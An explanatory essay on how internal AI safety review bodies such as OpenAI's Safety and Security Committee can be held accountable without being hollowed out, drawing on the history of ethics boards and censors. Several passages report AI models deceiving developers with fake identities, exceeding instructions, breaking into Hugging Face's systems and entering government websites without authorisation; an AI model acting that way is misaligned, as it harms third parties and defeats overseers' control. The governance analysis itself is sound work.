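# Keeping internal AI safety review bodies accountable without hollowing them out

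## What review bodies do and the two ways they fail

A review body is a committee or office whose approval an organisation needs, or whose objection counts, before it releases, publishes or does something. Universities and hospitals use such bodies to vet research on people. Governments and industries have used them to license plays, films and comics. More recently, AI companies have set up their own to judge whether a model is safe enough to deploy or a research result safe enough to publish. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board, for instance, can require safeguards or halt OpenAI's releases.

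Reviewers with the power to refuse a release need some restraint, since they can be mistaken, slow or too fond of their own authority. That restraint is usually called accountability, which means reviewers must explain a decision to someone entitled to ask (answerability) and face a consequence if the explanation fails. Inside an AI company, however, the people best placed to hold reviewers to account are executives, product teams and investors, and most of them want the release to go ahead. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) raise the opposite concern in *Who Can Say No?*, arguing that competition among companies, investors and countries has left nobody in a position to refuse at all. Both concerns can be valid at once, and addressing one can make the other worse.

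### Prior review and its alternatives

Prior review means judging an action before it happens, rather than punishing or repairing harm afterwards. Release review is prior review of putting an AI model into use, whether inside the company or outside it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal deployment, where a model is available only within the company, than about how they decide on public releases. Some researchers suspect that companies largely lack governance for internal deployment decisions.

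A decision-maker can ignore an adviser's opinion, but must deal with a review body's objection before going ahead. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets up an internal Safety Advisory Group that can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or find the safeguards too weak. The group is advisory because the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which may include accepting whatever risk remains. A body with a veto can stop an action, and the people who want the action cannot override it. Many bodies fall between the two, because overriding their objections is possible but requires something like a written reason or a vote of the directors. If a manager can override an objection without any such requirement, the body only advises, even if its charter says otherwise.

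An auditor checks whether people followed the rules, or whether a claim holds up, and reports the result. Audits and reviews can both take place before a release, but they differ in their power to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators of AI systems can currently look and warn, but cannot stop anything.

Under liability, a court orders compensation or a regulator imposes a fine after harm occurs, and the prospect of either makes people more careful beforehand. An advantage over prior review is that liability responds to injuries people have suffered instead of forecasts, and doesn't delay harmless projects along with dangerous ones. *The case against ethics review in the social sciences*, by the historian Zachary Schrag (2011), raises complaints and lawsuits as an alternative partly for this reason. It argues that waiting for grievances would show what wrongs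 social scientists actually commit, which ethics committees now have to guess.

But liability is of little use where nobody can undo the harm or pay for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an irreversible decision is under control only if someone can prevent or constrain it in advance. The case for release review relies heavily on this argument, which is strong for the gravest harms but weak for those the company can quickly correct, such as an embarrassing chatbot reply.

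### Three records to learn from

Institutional review boards (IRBs) are the US committees that must approve research on human subjects; other countries call them research ethics committees. They grew out of medical scandals. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) recounts how, after the Second World War, a tribunal at Nuremberg tried 23 defendants for experiments on concentration camp prisoners, convicted 16, and set out ten conditions for permissible experiments. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, reported that he had found serious ethical problems in 12 of 100 consecutive articles in one excellent journal.

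In 1972, the press exposed the Tuskegee study. Since 1932, the US Public Health Service had followed 399 Black men with syphilis in Alabama, without their informed consent, to record the natural course of the disease. Penicillin had become the treatment of choice by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it, according to the CDC's *Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The study did get some review, but the Service, which wanted the data, was also the one deciding whether to keep collecting them. White writes that officials decided the data were too important to abandon, and reached similar conclusions in later years, most recently in 1969.

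In 1966 the US Surgeon General issued a policy calling for independent review of research projects before they began, according to *Implementation of Common Rule Changes to the Informed Consent Form*. Federal regulations followed in May 1974, and two months later Congress created a national commission on human research and made review boards a condition of federal research money. The commission's premise was that investigators should not judge their own studies alone, because their pursuit of knowledge can conflict with their concern for their subjects. Its best-known product, *The Belmont Report* (1979), named three principles: respect for persons (treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protect those who are less able to), beneficence (do no harm, and weigh benefits against harms) and justice (share the burdens and benefits of research fairly).

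IRBs existed before the Belmont Report, the best-known statement of their principles, although many writers trace them to it, including Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) in *ESR*. Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi (2022), in *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles*, conclude that the report did not shape even the basic 1981 federal rules on ethics review.

In 1991 fifteen US federal departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared set of rules for research on human subjects. Under the revised text, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) in the Code of Federal Regulations, an institutional review board (IRB) can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and can later suspend its approval. The IRB has a full veto, because university officials may not approve a study without the IRB's approval, though they may turn down one it has approved. The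 US Government Accountability Office counted about 2,300 of these boards in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), most of them at universities.

Censorship boards license films, plays, books or comics before the public may see them. In Britain the Lord Chamberlain, an officer of the royal household, licensed new plays from 1737 until 1968. Chicago began to require police permits for films in 1907, and several US states set up film boards over the following decade. Industries also censored themselves, usually to keep the state out. British film companies founded a board in 1912, and American comics publishers founded one in 1954. Some of these bodies had legal force, while others relied on cinemas and distributors refusing to handle unlicensed work, which could be just as effective. American film boards kept wide discretion for half a century, until the Supreme Court imposed procedural limits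 on them in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Censors and AI release reviewers both have to predict what strangers will do with something after its release, which IRBs mostly do not.

Release and publication review at AI companies has the shortest and least public record. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) rank the decision to release a model or publish research among the most important points at which governance can reduce risk. They suggest that a company's ethics board could act as an IRB with a wider brief, covering safety and ethics in general. They cite as an example DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes.

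Reviewers can restrict a release as well as approve or reject it. In a staged release, a company puts out a smaller model and holds back the larger ones until it has looked for misuse. OpenAI coined the term for its language model GPT-2. In structured access, the company keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers use it through a programming interface, so it can screen them and cut off their access. Publishing research needs its own review because a finding can be dangerous even if no model is released with it.

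### Overreach and hollowing out

A review body overreaches when it uses its power for something other than preventing the harms it was created to prevent, or out of proportion to those harms. This can happen in a single decision or through mission creep, in which the body's demands grow gradually without anyone deciding that they should. A review body is hollowed out when it still meets and signs off on things but has lost its real power to stop them, and its approval no longer depends on what it finds.

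A review body can be too strict about minor matters and too lax about serious ones in the same review, so the two failures are not opposite ends of one scale with a sensible amount of strictness in the middle. In an invented case, a company wants to release a coding agent. Its review committee sends the launch file back three times, over the wording of a disclaimer, an ill-judged joke in a demonstration video and the order of the headings in the documentation, which delays the launch by twelve days. The same file has half a page on a security test in which the agent broke into a simulated hospital network. The testers had no time to repeat the run. The committee has no access to the logs, and nobody asks for them. The chief executive has already given investors a date, and the committee approves the launch on the thirteenth day.

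Suppose a review committee has spent three rounds on the wording of a product's disclaimer without looking into its hospital test. The product team complains of obstruction, outsiders complain of a rubber stamp, and both are right. If the chief executive responds to the team by giving the committee five days per launch, the arguments over wording will get shorter, but the committee will have less chance of looking into the test. If the directors respond to the outsiders by giving the committee a veto, the likely result is a fourth round on the disclaimer, unless the members also get the logs and somebody able to read them. A remedy has to address the specific failure, and calling a committee "too strict" or "too lax" rarely identifies that failure precisely enough.

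Real committees have come close to this. Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues (2016), in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, report a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases. In half of the reviews, they did not make the comparison of risks and benefits that the Common Rule requires. In 21% of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, they did not address ways to reduce it. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two studies through 35 IRBs. Most of the requested changes were again to consent documents, and 23 of those 65 changes concerned readability, syntax, usage and grammar.

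The figures do not show that dangerous studies got through. A consent form matters to the person who signs it, and a panel that does not discuss risk aloud may have weighed it on paper beforehand. But the figures do show where the panels directed their limited attention. In a passage Schrag quotes, Jerry Menikoff, who directed the federal office that oversees IRBs, pointed out that the time a committee spends on one study is unavailable for others. Overreaching on small matters therefore leaves a committee less time for large ones.

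People saw both dangers before the system was fully built. According to Schrag, social scientists feared what the new committees might become as early as 1966, and the sociologist Gresham Sykes recorded their fears in a conference report the following year. Some institutions, Sykes wrote, "may be over-zealous to insure the strictest possible interpretation". He added that committees might lack the knowledge to judge specialised work, and that faculty factions might use review against their rivals. He also warned that a committee "might become a mere rubber stamp", offering "the appearance of a solution, rather than the substance". Schrag finds that the complaints of the next half-century largely follow Sykes's list. The ones he collects are mostly about excessive zeal, which is to be expected, since researchers know when a committee has blocked their project and can write about it, while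 a study that was approved too easily draws no complaints unless it hurts someone.

### Where the comparison breaks down

IRBs protect the people in the study. Under the Common Rule, a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge as risks, but those effects are much of what a release reviewer worries about. Bernstein and colleagues observe that most AI research therefore falls outside IRB review. At Stanford, they extended the IRB idea to society at large by requiring researchers to work through their project's risks to society with a faculty panel before receiving money from a large AI grant programme. The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who responded to a survey felt that it had influenced their design. The panel had no veto, because the funder kept the final decision.

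Consent is another difference. A patient can read the form and decline, but a person harmed by someone else's use of a released model never had that choice. A release reviewer therefore cannot leave part of the judgement to the people at risk.

Censors mostly feared what a story would do to the minds or morals of its audience. Such harm is hard to define and even harder to measure, and adults could fairly reply that they would rather decide for themselves. An AI safety reviewer might instead ask whether a model would help a novice grow a pathogen, which tests can at least partly answer. But the history of censorship applies almost directly when a company reviews its researchers' papers, or what a model may write about politics or sex.

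Release review protects third parties, and some of the harms at stake may be large and permanent. If a study causes unexpected serious harm, an IRB can stop it by suspending its approval. A company that runs a model on its own servers can similarly shut it off, but a company that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot, because anyone can copy them. Banning fifty harmless comics to catch one vicious one seems excessive, but the same ratio might be justified if the one were a model that helped somebody start an epidemic. The older records are therefore a poor guide to how strict release review should be. They are more useful for understanding how committees behave and how the people under review learn to work around them.

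Their legal basis also differs. An IRB's refusal binds university officials because federal regulations forbid them to override it, and public censors drew their power from statutes and ordinances. Most AI review bodies exist because a company chose to create them, and that company can usually change their members, remit or powers.

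## What AI companies' review bodies can stop

Companies write the rules for their own review bodies, so a body's title is a poor guide to its power. If the reviewers object and the managers still want to go ahead, what happens next depends on which of five powers the reviewers hold.

| Power | What the body can do | What managers can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion on a release | Decide otherwise |
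| Demand information | Require test results, logs or answers | Supply them, then decide as they like |
| Delay | Hold a release until a date passes or the company meets a condition | Wait, or meet the condition |
| Veto | Refuse a release | Nothing, unless they can change the body's members or powers |
| Stop work under way | Halt a training run, an experiment or internal use, or withdraw a released model | Nothing, until the body lets the work resume |

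A review body can hold one of these powers without the others, such as a veto without the right to demand logs. The right to demand information is more useful to a body whose approval is also required for a release, because it can delay the release until it gets an answer.

The power to stop work under way matters because a model can do damage before anyone proposes releasing it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A committee that reviews only releases would have had no authority to stop those tests.

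### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, ranks lowest on this scale. It can request another test but cannot require one, because leadership makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions.

According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, also needs such safeguards during development. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient after hearing advice from the company's Safety Advisory Group, so these rules stop a release only when leadership agrees that the safeguards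 fall short.

The group's role also depends on a document that OpenAI can rewrite, and the company was doing so in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California and EU law. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging threats, capability thresholds and safeguards. The framework also mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys outside the company.

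That omission matters legally because OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53 if it violates the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI responds that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The group may well be working exactly as before. But if the critics have read the two documents correctly, leadership could bypass the group without violating the framework that California enforces.

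### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024 to make recommendations to the board. That September, after the committee's 90-day review, the company made it an oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee the same year. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) states that company leaders will brief the SSC on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the SSC, together with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

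This was a real power to delay, but the SSC shared it with the board, and it depended on the company's promise. A committee that relies on briefings also learns mainly what the briefers think it should hear. OpenAI reduced this problem a little by promising the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams.

This changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain lists. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, with a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on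 safety and security. It may require safeguards, including halting a model's release.

The agreements also gave the nonprofit some means of enforcing this. It appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the corporation's board meetings. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the chair may also see the information the corporation's board receives about AI safety decisions.

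Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the SSC already had. That is a fair description of the powers, since the committee could already help to delay a release. The larger change is that if OpenAI withdrew those powers now, two state attorneys general could object that it had broken an agreement. Before October 2025, OpenAI could have withdrawn them with another announcement.

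On paper, the SSC can veto releases, but the scope of that veto is unclear because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security". Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's concerns range from bioweapons and cyberattacks to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. If the contract defines safety and security more narrowly, managers could treat a disputed launch as a business decision that doesn't need the committee's approval.

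It is also unclear whether the SSC can stop a training run. Under the agreements, it oversees safety in development as well as deployment, but the strongest remedy they name is halting a release. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework to match the agreements. The last update was in April 2025, and the framework did not mention that the SSC could stop a deployment. An employee who relied on it would conclude that leadership makes the final decision.

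The best evidence of how the SSC has used its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said, in the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review on many other occasions, that those requests had also delayed models, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Six months earlier he had declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

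This is sworn evidence from the person best placed to know, although he has a reason to show the committee in a good light. The testimony shows that the SSC has affected release dates, more often by asking questions than by formally requesting a delay. He did not say which models were involved, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. His account is equally consistent with delays of two days or two months, though it would be easier to understand why nobody objected if the delays were short.

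### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. On 28 September it announced that it was holding back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

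Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

News outlets described the decision differently. The Associated Press called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. Jackson wrote that the company was scrapping the October release but would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI dropped one version but kept the base model. If a version never behaves well enough to release, delaying it until it does has the same effect as refusing to release it.

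None of these outlets identifies who made the decision. The safety staff raised the objection and Jain announced the result, but under the Preparedness Framework, leadership decides after staff make a recommendation. The SSC could have required the halt, though neither the Associated Press nor Jackson mentions it. Management most likely made the decision on the advice of its safety staff. This is an inference from OpenAI's written procedure, and the SSC may have pressed for the same result or only heard about it afterwards.

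If that is what happened, the advice on GPT-6.1 Astra worked on managers who were inclined to take it, as Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown at the time. They still accepted a commercial loss on safety grounds, because the decision came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and, as Jackson notes, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. The case doesn't show whether the same advice would have stopped managers who were determined to release the model.

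Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects to leaving such decisions to companies. A company has strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market, and competitors may take advantage of its restraint. Jackson therefore wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. The objection applies even when a company decides well, because a good decision offers little security if it depended on the goodwill of the people who made it.

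A power to halt releases cannot address problems discovered after a release, as may have happened with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as better aligned than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The two sets of tests measured different things, so their results need not contradict each other. But if the institute's findings had persuaded the SSC that the release was a mistake, the committee would have needed the power to withdraw the model. The published account of the agreements does not settle whether it has that power.

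### Pauses in training

OpenAI has paused work already under way several times. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident while it improved the isolation of its training systems and expanded monitoring. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for longer. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

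OpenAI used "we" when describing the August pauses and did not say that the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC ordered them. Going by the public record, management has used the strongest power listed in the table, and it is unclear whether any reviewer could have used it against management's wishes.

OpenAI has also added a check before internal use. According to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, staff may not start using such a model until it has passed a "blocking alignment evaluation process". This closes part of the gap left by release review. The evaluation works like a veto, but it can only block a model for problems its designers thought to measure, and the people who set the pass mark can presumably lower it. OpenAI did not identify those people in the overview or explain who, if anyone, can grant an exception.

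### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who makes sure the company follows its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version of that policy, which Anthropic has since revised, the officer and the chief executive together made the final judgement on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. The officer therefore had more power than an adviser, but was still an employee of a company the chief executive runs. The board had to approve changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust has indirect influence over any one release because it elects some members of the board, which can replace the chief executive.

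Outsiders have less information about most other companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published frameworks of twelve companies in 2025, and one criterion was whether the company had an executive dedicated to managing risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Eight companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, scored zero. On whether companies involved internal auditors, seven of the twelve scored zero. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

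These scores rate documents, which may omit a powerful risk officer or describe in detail one whom everybody ignores. Vague wording still matters in practice, because an employee who thinks a manager has improperly overridden the reviewers needs a rule to point to. It also makes these companies' review bodies hard to place in the table. For instance, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee could have played its part in the AlphaFold release whether it had a veto or could only advise.

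Anthropic's most recent stop came from its leadership. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Amodei can pause work without waiting for a committee to meet or make a formal finding, and he can pause work that no committee has authority over. But a chief executive who can order a delay can usually also end it. If Amodei decided before January that a competitor was getting too close, he could start the training early unless the board stopped him. A stop imposed by a body outside his control would last until that body was satisfied, even if he changed his mind. The two kinds of stop look the same while the executive and the reviewers agree, so a voluntary delay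 is weak evidence of what would happen if they disagreed.

### Whether an unused veto counts

The SSC has used its power to delay, but Kolter did not testify to any outright refusal. A lack of refusals could mean that managers take the veto seriously enough to fix or abandon anything the committee would reject. For example, a product team that expects questions about a biology test will run the test before the meeting, leaving the committee no reason to refuse. It could also mean that the committee avoids refusing because it expects to lose the dispute. There would be zero vetoes in both cases, so the number of vetoes alone isn't enough to distinguish a strong committee from a timid one.

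A veto can be real even if it has never been used. An IRB that has never rejected a study still has the veto that federal rules give it, and university officials and everyone who submits a study know this. The veto is real because somebody outside the university would act if the officials ignored it.

By that standard, the SSC's veto has a reasonable basis in law. If managers released a model over its refusal, the nonprofit could remove the corporation's directors, and the attorneys general could hold OpenAI to the agreements. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the nonprofit would mostly be removing its own directors from the corporation's board. The contract is also unpublished, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive a planned stock market listing.

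There is less evidence of what the committee can stop in practice. Its requests have changed release dates, so it has some influence. The agreements also allow it to require delays, but by Kolter's account it requested them and nobody resisted. The SSC's veto remains untested until the people who want a release refuse the committee's request to stop and have to stop anyway.

### The case for a formal veto

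Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that committees overseeing the military use of AI research need at least a formal veto. They want universities, funders and others to set up committees with a protected right to block the transfer or deployment of a technology when there is a credible risk of misuse.

They see three ways in which ethics review without a veto fails. Responsibility is spread over so many people that nobody has both the authority and the duty to stop anything. Institutions that voluntarily hold back lose money and influence to those that don't. And paperwork can replace action, because people who have documented a risk feel they have dealt with it. This last argument applies well beyond the military. A company could record every warning from its advisory committee, release the model anyway, and still show that it had considered safety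 thoroughly.

An appendix turns the argument into a small mathematical model, in which harm on a scale from 0 to 100 is

harm = 100 × (1 − *D* × *ρ* × *r*).

Here *D* is how thoroughly an institution reviews and documents the risks, *ρ* (rho) is the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce, and *r* is how much restraint institutions show. All three run from 0 to 1. Without a veto, *ρ* shrinks as more people become involved. With the default settings of six actors and a 95% chance of coordination at each step, it is 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 0.13. Competition also keeps *r* low, at 0.15 by the model's equations. With these values, even perfect review and documentation (*D* = 1) reduces harm only from 100 to about 98.

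To model a veto, Sahoo and colleagues set *ρ* to 1 and restraint to whatever level the veto enforces. If that level is 0.8, harm falls to 20. This improvement follows from the assumption that the veto works, so it isn't evidence that a real one would. If a veto exists only on paper and the enforced level is zero, restraint in the model is also zero and harm returns to 100, slightly worse than with no veto.

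The historical comparisons are also uneven. IRBs have a binding veto, and Sahoo and colleagues credit them with making research less harmful than it was at the time of the Tuskegee study. That is plausible, but the paper offers no figures that separate the boards' effect from that of new laws and public outrage. The nuclear example fits less well. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect facilities and refer violations to the UN Security Council, but, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot impose sanctions itself. In the terms used here, it mostly demands information and leaves it to others to stop violations.

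A review committee's veto would be easier to apply to military transfers than to model releases. A university that licenses software to a weapons manufacturer knows the recipient and can ask about the purpose, so a committee can check the deal against a list of forbidden uses. A company that releases a chatbot has millions of users with different purposes. Its reviewers have to estimate what some of them might do, so any rule written in advance for when to veto a release will be much less precise.

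The paper contradicts itself about whether committees should control publication. It says that only transfer and deployment would be restricted, not inquiry or publication. Yet its sample rule for research grants requires a committee to review work before publication, and its facial recognition case study treats individual papers as ones a committee could have vetoed. This ambiguity is serious for an AI company because the same committee could end up judging both models and the research its colleagues want to publish.

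Sahoo and colleagues recognise that people can abuse a veto, and propose limits on it. In their example, a university committee would need five votes out of eight to block something, would have 30 days to decide, and would publish its reasons. They answer the objection that hostile officials might capture such a committee by saying that the alternative is no governance and certain militarisation. That reply does not apply to AI companies, which have held back models and paused training voluntarily. A formal veto would add protection when managers disagree with the review body, and its value depends on how often they would otherwise go ahead and be wrong.

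## How ethics boards came to review more and more

A firm veto can still cause trouble if nobody has settled what it covers. IRBs began by reviewing medical experiments. Within a few decades many were also reviewing oral history interviews, although for most of that time nobody had publicly decided that they should.

This is mission creep, though critics tend to use the term for any growth they dislike. Sometimes a review body should take on more. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, the company had good reason to extend review from releases to tests, because the harm had already happened and reviewers could plausibly have prevented it. If the directors had extended the review openly and recorded why, nobody could fairly have called it creep. An open decision to extend review can still be a mistake if there is no evidence of harm, and the history of IRBs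 includes both this mistake and mission creep.

### From medical experiments to interviews

The Surgeon General's February 1966 policy requiring prior review was about medical research. Dael Wolfle, who co-wrote the recommendation behind it, later said he and his colleagues had certainly not meant it to cover surveys or questionnaires. James Shannon, the director of the National Institutes of Health, disagreed. In his view, the scientist who "really raises hell" was the one who probed an insecure person's sex life. That December, the Public Health Service announced that review would cover all research on people, including social science. In *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, Schrag (2009) reconstructs the decision from government memos and finds that officials relied on hypothetical cases and spent little time learning what social scientists did.

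After the Tuskegee scandal, officials rushed to turn the policy into federal regulations because they feared that Congress would hand the matter to a separate agency. They published the rules in May 1974 without settling whether the rules should cover social research. The national commission that Congress then set up had survey data on 2,039 projects. Three reported a breach of confidentiality that had harmed or embarrassed someone, and four of the 729 behavioural projects reported harmful effects. The commission still proposed a definition of human subjects research that covered almost any study in which a researcher talked to people.

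Social scientists fought back. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, had joined the dispute when MIT's board stopped a colleague from interviewing Boston activists who were breaking the law to oppose school busing, because prosecutors might use the interviews against them. The regulations of 1981 gave the critics most of what they wanted. They applied only to research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) paid for, and they exempted an interview unless three conditions all held:

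- the records identified the person;
- disclosure could damage the person legally, financially or at work;
- the questions concerned sensitive behaviour of the person's own, such as drug use or crime.

The department announced that the exemptions would exclude most social science from review, but they soon began to shrink. Within months the federal office in charge, the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), was offering universities model agreements that encouraged them to apply federal standards to research without federal funding. Edward Pattullo, who had chaired Harvard's IRB, estimated that most universities had signed by 1985.

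In 1991 a committee of federal employees, which had held no open meetings, deleted the third condition and added damage to "reputation" to the second. As a result, the rule no longer exempted an interview in which a nurse tells a researcher, under her own name, that her hospital is badly run. She could lose her job over the interview, but the 1981 rule had exempted it because it did not concern her own drug use or crimes.

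In 1995 OPRR advised universities that researchers should not decide for themselves whether their work was exempt. A historian whose project was plainly exempt now had to ask the board, or another official, to confirm it. Schrag found no evidence that OPRR had shown that the exemptions were commonly misused. In *Oral History, Human Subjects, and Institutional Review Boards*, Shopes dates the growing review of oral historians' interviews to around this time.

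The 1966 extension was an explicit decision based on thin evidence. The changes after 1981 were closer to mission creep. Officials decided on each one but treated it as a technical matter, and nobody announced that the government was taking back its promise to leave most social science alone.

### The shutdowns of 1999 and 2000

For a while universities could interpret all this loosely, because OPRR seldom inspected anyone. Between April 1997 and May 1998 it investigated only one institution on site. In June 1998 the department's Inspector General warned that IRBs were overloaded and their effectiveness was in jeopardy. Over the next 21 months OPRR investigated ten institutions on site and reviewed the documents of more than 140 others, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000). It made seven of them suspend some or all of their federally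 funded research.

In May 1999, OPRR, the federal regulator, halted human research at Duke University Medical Center, and this suspension frightened universities more than any other. The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999) lists some of OPRR's complaints. Two administrators from the office that handled grants and contracts sat on the IRB, which gave them an obvious conflict of interest. The board had not properly reviewed ongoing projects, and there was too much research for one board. Duke sent two plans to fix the problems, and OPRR found both unsatisfactory. The suspension lasted only four days, according to a timeline in the forum post *AstralCodexTen IRB history error*. But the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) reports that within a year regulators had halted some or all clinical research at seven other centres.

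These were real faults in medical research, and an 18-year-old died in a gene transfer trial that same September, so regulators had good reason to look harder at medicine. But universities tightened control in every field. *Toward a Natural History of Ethical Censorship* (Katz, 2007) describes a national panic among research administrators, who feared losing all their federal funding. Around 2000, campuses ended what remained of researchers' freedom to declare their own work exempt, although no new harm had emerged in social science. The American Association of University Professors met with associations of historians, anthropologists and others in November 1999 and May 2000 to hear about their experiences with review boards, and described those experiences in *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*.

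This was nearly the opposite of what the Inspector General had recommended in 1998, which was lighter workloads and more attention to studies after approval. In 2000 the office found that IRBs were still inundated and spent too much effort on duties "of questionable protective value". Sending them thousands of interview projects was bound to make both problems worse.

### Five causes of mission creep

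In 2006, C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues named five causes of this growth in *The Illinois White Paper*, published through the University of Illinois. The university's Chicago campus had been through a suspension, and Black lists others in *Research and Human Subjects*.

One cause is that the system rewards paperwork. An inspector can check minutes and signatures far more easily than the quality of a committee's thinking. Virginia Commonwealth University's research was suspended although OPRR had identified no participants harmed by a study (VCU News, 2000). A board that expects such an inspection has reason to demand more documents, and an interview project can supply them as well as a drug trial can. The sociologist Laura Stark observed three university boards and found that all of them judged proposals partly by their spelling and typing errors (cited in Schrag, 2011).

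The definitions are also unclear. The commission defined research as a formal investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and it is debatable whether a biography does that. As early as 1968, officials worried that they might need compliance agreements from the YMCA and parent-teacher associations. Boards have a reason to take on doubtful cases, since a review takes only an hour or two and they may later have to defend a decision to skip it. By the time Katz was writing, boards on some campuses were reviewing work in creative writing and the visual arts.

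Universities then applied federal rules to research that received no federal money. A single standard is easy to administer and seems fair. But a university that adopted it by ticking a box on its agreement with the government also gave the federal office authority over that research. A missing form in a self-financed interview project could become a federal compliance problem.

The fear of shutdown was worse because the penalty could fall on the whole institution. Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal research money and could review all its interview projects for a total of $500,000. If administrators fear losing a full year's money, the extra review seems worth buying even if it lowers the chance of that loss by only one in 400. This calculation leaves out the time researchers lose to the reviews.

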